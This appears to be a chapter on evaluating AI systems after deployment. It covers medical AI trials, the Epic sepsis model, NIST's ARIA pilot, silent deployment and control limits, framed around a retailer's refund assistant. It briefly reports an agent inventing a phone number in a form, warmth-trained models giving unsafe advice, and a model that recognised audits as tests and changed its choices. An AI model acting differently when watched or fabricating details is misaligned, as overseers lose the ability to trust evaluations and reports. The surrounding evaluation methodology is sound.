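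Trials with people have had better results when the users had medical training or the system had a narrower role. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model chose the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, and those without one 32.4%. Medical students may know better than the public which facts to give a model and which suggestions to reject. But medical training does not guarantee good results. Bean and colleagues cite earlier research in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and worse than the model alone.

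*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot that interviews patients at two Chinese hospitals before they see a specialist. Patients, doctors, nurses and managers helped design it. The chatbot asks about the patient's history, so patients don't have to work out what is important, and sends a report that the specialist can check. The trial randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot alone, use it with help from staff, or not use it.

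Consultations averaged 3.14 minutes after patients had used the chatbot alone, 28.7% less than the 4.41 minutes without it. Specialists rated the coordination of care at 3.69 out of 5 with the chatbot's reports and 1.73 without them. Help from staff made no significant difference. The chatbot runs on a small model from OpenAI's GPT-4 series, so a more capable model can't explain the favourable result.

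The comparison favored the chatbot in one respect, because the control group's reports contained only the patient's age and sex. Shorter consultations also don't show that patients became healthier. Specialists spent about 11 seconds longer reading the chatbot's reports, so they saved 65 seconds rather than 76. Patients spent three and a half minutes with the chatbot, so their total time in conversation went up.

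### Good advice that staff didn't follow

A system can also give good advice to trained staff without a measurable effect on patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya from April to July 2025. The clinics' staff were mostly clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to consult. The researchers randomly assigned 103 of them to work with or without a language model that automatically checked their notes and generated comments. It showed a red alert when it classified something in the notes as wrong or harmful.

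Experts reviewed the model's output in 1,000 cases with red alerts and rated 91.8% of it as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. But the clinical officers followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the officers' decision to follow or disregard the advice unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of those whose clinical officer had the model and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the researchers estimated that the model reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the confidence interval ran from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase. The model did improve the clinical officers' notes, including the diagnoses and treatment plans.

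The trial can't show whether patients would have benefited if staff had followed the advice. Treatment rarely failed in either group, so better advice could have prevented few failures, and the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. It does show that a high rating for the model's advice was a poor predictor of how staff would use it. If the retailer's employees see the assistant's reasons for escalating a case, the retailer should measure both how good those reasons are and how often employees act on the good ones.

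### The Epic sepsis model

One of Mondal and Bhardwaj's cases, a sepsis system, shows what can happen when a hospital's patients and definitions differ from the developer's. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic patient records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a risk score from a patient's records and alerted staff when the score was high.

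Epic reported an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its model. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan measured 0.63 at their own hospital. AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. MedCity News (2021) described the 0.63 result as classifying patients correctly 63% of the time, but AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how many it classifies correctly.

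Nearly a fifth of patients triggered an alert from the Epic Sepsis Model, but MedCity News reports that it identified only 7% of the patients with sepsis whom clinicians had missed. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study.

The two AUCs differed partly because they were based on different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which are imprecise and not what matters to patients. Hospitals assign these codes for payment, but doctors need to know when the illness begins.

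The model also used antibiotic orders to calculate its score. Doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect an infection, so the model could gain accuracy by repeating that suspicion. The refund assistant's fraud flag would have the same fault if one of its inputs was whether an employee had opened an investigation.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which learns from each hospital's own past patients and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. It did better than the first version at all four, but the results still varied. The table shows the score at which each health system would have to raise an alert to catch 60% of sepsis cases, and the precision at that score:

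| Health system | AUC | Alert score needed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

If Michigan used Emory's alert score of 37, it would catch fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. MetroHealth has the highest AUC but not the highest precision, because sepsis is rarest there.

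The number of alerts remains a problem, because staff would have to handle 21 to 35 of them to catch one case that would develop within 12 hours. Silencing repeated alerts for eight hours would reduce the total but wouldn't make the remaining ones more accurate.

The new model needs a blood count to make reliable predictions during a patient's first hour, and some hospitals are slower to get one. The researchers therefore excluded the 30.1% of sepsis cases at Michigan that met the criteria in the first hour without a blood count. The share at Emory was 9.8%. The table therefore leaves out patients for whom the model had no reliable prediction.

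Alerts can also affect the data researchers use to judge them. In this study, a case counted as sepsis only if doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert might prompt those orders. The share of patients counted as having sepsis stayed about the same after the new version arrived, so this effect was probably small. The study didn't measure whether the alerts saved lives.

As of August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one. Wong and colleagues recommend that hospitals test the model on their own patients. A retailer that buys a fraud flag should likewise test it on its own cases and use them to choose the alert score.

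### The evaluation gap

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) uses the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between results in pre-release tests and performance in real use. It cites several studies of small changes to inputs, which found that adding irrelevant information to a maths problem can significantly reduce a model's accuracy and that a pop-up advertisement can derail an agent working on a website. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday life in the US but only 12% of those about Ethiopia.

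In one study, models trained to sound warm made mistakes 10 to 30 percentage points more often than the original models, for example by endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores hardly changed. A retailer that makes its refund assistant friendlier should therefore retest the assistant's decisions. In another study, experienced programmers took 19% longer on complex tasks when they used AI but believed it had made them more productive. The retailer can use employees' opinions of the assistant to find problems, but it should also measure how long the work takes.

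Bengio and colleagues reviewed research published before December 2025. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, so some of the review's examples no longer describe the best systems. Better models can close part of the gap between test results and real use, but even a perfect model will lack an important fact that a customer leaves out unless the model asks for it.

*Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) examined whether benchmarks measure this kind of interaction. Two trained coders read the documentation of 11 benchmarks, and later five more. They scored each benchmark from 0 (absent) to 2 (explicitly measured) on eight aspects of interaction, such as clarifying vague requests, remembering what the user said and repairing misunderstandings.

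None of the 16 benchmarks measured whether the system helps users check its output, for example by citing a source or stating its uncertainty. Among the first 11, only τ-bench got any credit for letting users steer how the system reaches an answer, and its score was just 1. Four benchmarks tested interaction in some depth, but mostly different parts of it. A buyer could see good scores on all four and still not know whether a customer can check the reason for a refusal.

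The researchers chose these benchmarks for their influence or relevance, so the results don't describe benchmarks in general. The strict scoring could also have given zeros to benchmarks that partly covered an aspect. And a zero means that a benchmark doesn't measure an aspect, not that the systems perform badly on it.

They also tested three leading models with different instructions and scored 180 conversations. Telling the models to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score but had no measurable effect on another. If the retailer tells its assistant to quote the relevant clause of the returns policy, the retailer should check that the instruction still works whenever it changes the model.

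Models may also behave differently when they treat a situation as a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this influenced a choice. It adds that Anthropic gave little indication of how the model's behaviour changed.

### Matching the failure to a test

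Each of these failures leaves different signs, which help the retailer decide what to test next:

| Failure | Visible sign | Test that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers leave out important facts | The decision fits the messages but not what happened | People receive a situation to act out and write to the assistant in their own words |
| Customers misread the answer | They phone to ask what it meant, or give up a valid claim | After the chat, someone asks them what the assistant decided and what they can do next |
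| Local cases or definitions differ | Scores or alert rates differ from the vendor's | The system runs on recent local cases, with the shop's own definition of a correct result |
| Employees disregard good output | They often overrule decisions that experts consider right | Employees decide similar cases with and without the output |
| There are too many alerts | Employees close alerts within seconds | The retailer counts the alerts per real fraud at its own alert score |
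| The model recognises the test | It mentions a test, or does better in tests than in use | The same graders score test conversations and similar real ones |

The retailer can start with conversations that ended badly. A reviewer finds out what actually happened in each case, then checks whether the customer stated the important facts, whether the assistant drew the right conclusion from them, and whether the customer or employee acted on it. If most of the failures began with a missing fact, having the assistant ask one more question, such as whether anyone was hurt, may help more than renting a more capable model.

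## Testing in the setting and after release

Stored requests can't show whether customers will mention the burn from a faulty kettle or whether employees will read the fraud alerts. To find out, the retailer has to observe people using the refund assistant, first in trials and then for as long as it is in use.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST piloted a way of combining such observations with scripted tests in its ARIA programme. Five organisations submitted seven AI applications to the pilot, as Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The three tasks were discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals for people with dietary restrictions, and giving accurate travel information. These stood in for riskier tasks, so that keeping a spoiler secret, for example, represented protecting personal or proprietary information. An application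 that keeps spoilers secret may still reveal a home address, so the substitution needs its own evidence of construct validity.

NIST tested the applications at three levels:

| Level | Who interacts with the application | In the meal-planning task |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | A script with fixed prompts | Eight prompts about hamburgers and hot dogs for 4 July, including one for someone with coeliac disease |
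| Red teaming | People who try to make it break its rules | They try to get a recipe that contains a forbidden ingredient |
| Field testing | People with an ordinary goal | They plan a meal that suits their own diet or preferences |

Seven annotators then labelled 508 dialogues, marking, for example, outdated information or broken guardrails. The red teamers and field testers also filled in questionnaires, in which field testers rated how accurate and complete the information was and how likely they were to cook the meal. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* describes the test environment as a simulation of deployment, and testers did not have to eat the meals the application recommended.

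### How the meal planner scored 6.30

NIST combined the answers in the Contextual Robustness Index (CoRIx), which runs from 0 to 10, with higher scores for higher risk. The index is a "measurement tree", in which each score summarises the scores below it. These are the upper levels for the meal planner:

| | Annotators | Users | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 6.30 | No users | 6.30 |
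| Red teaming | 3.74 | 3.05 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 3.56 | 2.03 | 2.80 |
| Overall | | | 6.30 |

The combined score for each level of testing is the mean of the annotators' and users' scores, and the overall score is the highest of these three scores. Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) confirm these rules in *Branching Out*, and the published scores for the other two example applications also fit them. The annotators' 6.30 is the mean of five items, (9.00 + 7.00 + 5.33 + 4.24 + 5.95) / 5. A developer can therefore trace the overall score to its largest component, the 9.00 for basic functionality.

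If NIST had averaged the three levels instead, the meal planner would have scored (6.30 + 3.39 + 2.80) / 3 = 4.16. Averaging lets good results with users offset bad results in scripted tests. Taking the maximum prevents this, which is useful when any one of the levels might reveal a danger, but it also lets one unreliable result determine the score. Here the maximum came from model testing, where Greenberg and colleagues note that the high scores are based on small samples.

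Random errors also raise the maximum. If the true risk were 3 at every level and each measurement had a standard error of 1, the highest of the three scores would average about 3.85. Adding a fourth level could raise but never lower the overall score, so a company that tested more could look riskier. The retailer would do better to set a limit for each level and publish all the scores.

Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the gap between model testing and field testing. Users may have missed problems that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated scripted prompts badly, or the prompts may not resemble real use. Missed problems can't account for the whole gap, because annotators rated the field dialogues at 3.56, far below the 6.30 for model testing.

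The annotators' labels were uncertain too. Before calibration, which normally means agreeing on how to apply a question, they recorded a guardrail violation in 185 of 630 yes-or-no answers (29%). Another 334 answers gave no clear decision. The calibrated labels contain 49 violations in 267 answers (18%). The calibrated set is much smaller, so the difference may partly reflect which dialogues it covers. Still, reporting only the first figure could have made the applications look considerably worse.

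The pilot had only 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and the index doesn't yet include a measure of uncertainty. NIST also didn't decide which questions counted towards the score until after the testing. Greenberg and colleagues therefore use the scores to describe applications, not to rank them. A retailer couldn't use the index as a certificate either, because NIST's *ARIA Program Overview* rules out that use. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for organisations that want to run similar evaluations.

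### Silent deployment

The retailer can also test with live requests and increase the assistant's influence in stages.

| Stage | What happens | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent deployment | The assistant processes live requests, but nobody sees its output | Accuracy on current requests, differences between groups, the expected number of alerts | How customers and employees react |
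| Supervised pilot | An employee approves or changes each draft | Review time, corrections and misunderstandings | Whether customers are better off with the assistant |
| Randomized comparison | Chance determines which customers get the assistant | Its effect on errors, waiting times and repeat contacts | The rate of very rare errors, or effects that appear after the trial |
| Monitoring | Staff check samples during normal use | Whether results change | Why they changed |

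In *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) argue that human review may remain the right arrangement for many uses, so a system doesn't have to end up fully automated.

Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, ran a prediction model silently for six months in 2024. The model used records from a heart patient's first day to predict whether the child would stay for more than three days, which could help staff plan beds. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* (Rigny, Biggart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was 88% accurate on stored cases but about 78% accurate on the 1,052 admissions in the silent period, so its error rate nearly doubled.

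Rigny and colleagues call the results consistent with the earlier test, but the drop is more than four times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. A different mix of short and long stays can't fully explain it either, because the model recognised a smaller share of both (70% of short stays, down from 79%, and 82% of long stays, down from 91%). The hospital found the drop before any decision depended on the predictions. Rigny and colleagues also cite a silent trial in which the AUC of a model for a kidney condition in infants fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

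Other models perform about as well as they did in earlier tests. Campanella, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model*, tested a model for detecting a mutation from images of lung tumours. They limited it to samples from the original tumour because it did worse on cancer that had spread. They also used earlier cases to choose the scores at which a laboratory could skip a rapid genetic test. In the silent trial that followed, the AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.90 on earlier samples from original tumours. They calculate that using the model could avoid up to 43% of the rapid tests. This is a projection, since a silent trial doesn't change what the laboratory does.

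For the refund assistant, employees would answer customers as usual while the assistant made its own decisions in the background. Supervisors could then grade both sets of decisions without knowing who made them. But employees would be running the conversations, so if one asked whether anyone was hurt, the assistant would see the answer without having to ask. A silent test can therefore hide an assistant's failure to ask for missing facts, which was a large part of the problem in the *Nature Medicine* trial of medical chatbots.

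### Supervised pilots and randomized comparisons

In a supervised pilot, the assistant talks to customers itself, but an employee approves each decision. The retailer can record what employees change and how long they take. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that few changes may mean that the drafts are good or that reviewers aren't checking them. If supervisors find 8% of drafts unacceptable but employees change only 5%, at least three wrong decisions in every hundred reach customers. By planting some wrong drafts, the retailer could measure more directly how often employees miss them, provided the software stops those drafts before they take effect.

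Employees' corrections can also be wrong. Poursoltan and colleagues cite a study of hospital quality records in which human errors caused nearly half of the disagreements between reviewers and an AI system. A supervisor should therefore settle a sample of the disagreements before the retailer counts them as the assistant's mistakes.

A pilot can't show that the assistant improves the service. If fewer customers contact the shop again in the month after launch, the cause might be the end of the Christmas rush. If customers are randomly assigned to the assistant or to an employee, such changes affect both groups alike, so a difference larger than chance would likely produce is good evidence of the assistant's effect. The retailer should randomize by customer rather than by contact, because the results of someone who deals with the assistant one day and an employee the next can't be attributed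 to either.

Such comparisons need many cases. Suppose 10% of customers normally have to contact the shop again and the retailer hopes to reduce this to 8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200 customers

The groups can also affect each other. If the assistant takes over half the requests, employees have more time for the other half, and customers in both groups may get better service. The comparison would then understate the benefit of introducing the assistant.

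If the retailer can't randomize, it could introduce the assistant in one product category at a time and compare the changes across categories. This works only if the categories would have changed in the same way without the assistant, which is doubtful for winter coats and phones.

### Open-world evaluations of agents

Some agents work on a single task for days and deal with outside services, so running thousands of test cases would be impractical. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving an agent one or a few long, realistic tasks and studying its behaviour in detail. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, such as a check that the user is human, but they must record every intervention.

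In the first test, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. It wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, four times because of Apple's rules or technical faults and once through its own error, when it couldn't find login details it already had. The test cost about $1,000. Only $25 of that went on building and submitting the app, and the rest paid for the agent to keep checking whether Apple had replied.

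A pass-or-fail score would have missed much of what the logs recorded. When the agent reached the phone number field in Apple's form, it invented a number instead of asking for help. Kapoor and colleagues suspect they encouraged this by telling the agent that avoidable requests for help would count against it. The published app also had a sound switch that did nothing, so Apple's approval was weak evidence of quality.

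A test in which an agent succeeds once shows that it can do the task, but not how often it will. Kapoor and colleagues accept that such tests can't rank agents and are hard to reproduce. They recommend stating what the test measures, doing dry runs, watching the agent in real time, and publishing the logs and costs.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took a similar approach to research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use per paper, and asked the original researchers to review the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the reviewers scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and newer models may do better.

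If the retailer wanted the assistant to settle lost-parcel claims from start to finish, including emailing the courier, it could start by giving the assistant five real claims and reading everything it does. This would probably reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for. The retailer would still need a larger test to find out how common these failures are.

### Monitoring with late or missing outcomes

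Once the assistant is in normal use, its results can change as customers, products or the underlying model change. Methods for detecting this are still developing. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops on monitoring AI after release, and NIST (2026) reports repeated calls for more guidance on field studies and incident monitoring.

Shops often find out late whether a decision was right. A shop may learn that a refund was fraudulent only weeks later, when the returned item fails to arrive. Some wrong refusals are never discovered, because many customers give up without complaining. Supervisors should therefore check a random sample of all requests each week, including refusals that nobody has challenged.

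A system's effects can also distort the data used to evaluate it. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients, of whom 40 would become seriously ill without treatment, and staff prevent 20 of those cases. The records then show that only 20 of the flagged patients became ill, so the model's precision appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although it has helped 20 people. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that a hospital could mistake such a success for a decline in the model's performance.

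With the fraud flag, the distortion can go the other way. If employees investigate only flagged requests, they will find fraud only there, and the flag will seem to miss nothing. The retailer can correct this by also investigating a random sample of unflagged requests.

After any change to the model, the instructions or the returns policy, the retailer should rerun a stored set of requests, with the answer key updated for any new policy. For a larger change, such as a new model, it should also run the new version in the background while the old one stays in use, and grade both on fresh requests. If the vendor allows it, the retailer should keep the old version available until the new one has passed.

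### A control limit for weekly samples

Weekly results vary by chance, so the retailer needs a rule for when to act. Factories use control limits, which mark the range in which results should normally fall. Suppose a large test has established that the assistant handles 92% of requests acceptably, and supervisors check 200 requests a week. The lower limit is three standard errors below the expected rate:

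0.92 − 3 × √(0.92 × 0.08 / 200) = 0.862, or 86.2%

The limit falls between 172 acceptable cases a week (86.0%) and 173 (86.5%). If nothing has changed, the result will fall below it in about 0.3% of weeks, or about once in seven years.

The control limit doesn't replace the 90% pass mark. A weekly score of 88% is below the pass mark but could occur by chance when the true rate is 92%. The limit is also slow to detect small declines. If the true rate fell to 88%, the chance of an alarm in any given week would be only about 22%. Pooling four weeks gives 800 cases and a limit of 89.1%, which would detect the same decline about 82% of the time. The retailer could use both limits, though this would cause slightly more false alarms.

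A result below the limit should trigger these steps:

1. Employees go back to approving every decision before it takes effect.
2. A supervisor regrades the sample to rule out a grading mistake.
3. The team reads the failures and looks for a common cause, such as a new product or an unannounced change to the model.
4. The team fixes the fault and tests the assistant on fresh requests before it decides alone again.

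The retailer should restrict the assistant before looking for the cause, because a few days of extra approvals do less harm than a few days of wrong decisions. It should also check an unusually good week, since a score above the upper limit of 97.8% might mean that the graders have stopped noticing errors.

Serious errors need a stricter rule, since 200 cases are too few to measure their rate. Any payment to a wrong account should lead to an immediate investigation, whether it is found in the sample or reported by a customer or the bank.

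### Why operating records may not support a performance claim

Monitoring data often fails to support a company's claim that its system is better than a competitor's. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, using automated driving as their example. California has required companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automated driving stops and a person takes over. A company could have few disengagements because its cars drive well, because it chose easy roads or because its safety drivers rarely intervene.

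Lin and colleagues describe five ways in which records and claims can fail to match:

| Mismatch | In driving records | In refund records |
|---|---|---|
| Construct | A disengagement isn't the same as unsafe driving | A customer may complain about the policy, not a wrong decision |
| Exposure | Federal crash reports don't include the miles driven | A complaint count doesn't include the number of requests |
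| Domain | Companies drive on different roads and in different weather | January has more unwanted gifts than June |
| Capture | Some companies have better access to crash information | The shop may log complaints by chat but not by phone |
| Governance | The operator holds the detailed data | The retailer decides what to record and publish |

Accounting for the number of requests can reverse a conclusion drawn from complaint counts. Suppose complaints fall from 60 in January to 40 in March. If the assistant handled 6,000 requests in January and 3,000 in March, the complaint rate rose from 1.0% to 1.3%.

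The best driving study that Lin and colleagues discuss accounts for exposure by comparing crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo trips with estimates for human drivers. But the result applies only to roads and conditions like those in the study, and severe crashes are so rare that proving a difference can take hundreds of millions of miles. The analysis also relied on Waymo's own mileage data. Outsiders often can't do such a study without the cooperation of the operator, which has an interest in the result.

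The paper proposes an "evaluation contract", a written statement of the claim, outcome, exposure, conditions and data collection method. Nobody has yet tested the proposal, and it contains no new safety data. But it is plainly right that a company that doesn't record exposure from the start may be unable to reconstruct it later. The retailer should therefore log every request before launch, including those that customers abandon.

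### Cost, privacy and risk to customers

If a supervisor takes five minutes to check each request, a weekly sample of 200 takes about 17 hours. A sample of 50 would take about four hours, but the control limit would fall to 80.5%, so the shop would reliably detect only large faults. A validated AI grader could check more requests for less money.

Testing with real requests also means more people read customers' messages. The retailer can reduce the intrusion by removing names and addresses before grading, limiting who has access and deleting records once the dispute period ends. Researchers at Great Ormond Street used anonymised records and kept them inside the hospital's secure system. NIST required approval from its research protections office before it enrolled anyone in ARIA's user tests. A retailer has no such office, so someone outside the project should review the testing plan.

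If the retailer doesn't know whether the assistant is better, a randomized trial puts fewer customers at risk of worse service than launching it for everyone, and it provides a comparison group. The trial is fair, even though some customers may get worse service, if an employee can quickly correct mistakes and the retailer decides in advance which results would stop it.

For refunds, two or three weeks of silent deployment, a supervised pilot and weekly samples are probably enough to show whether the assistant's decisions remain acceptable. The retailer needs a randomized comparison only if it wants to know whether the assistant improves the service. For software that decides who receives a public benefit, a randomized comparison is much easier to justify, because a wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food.
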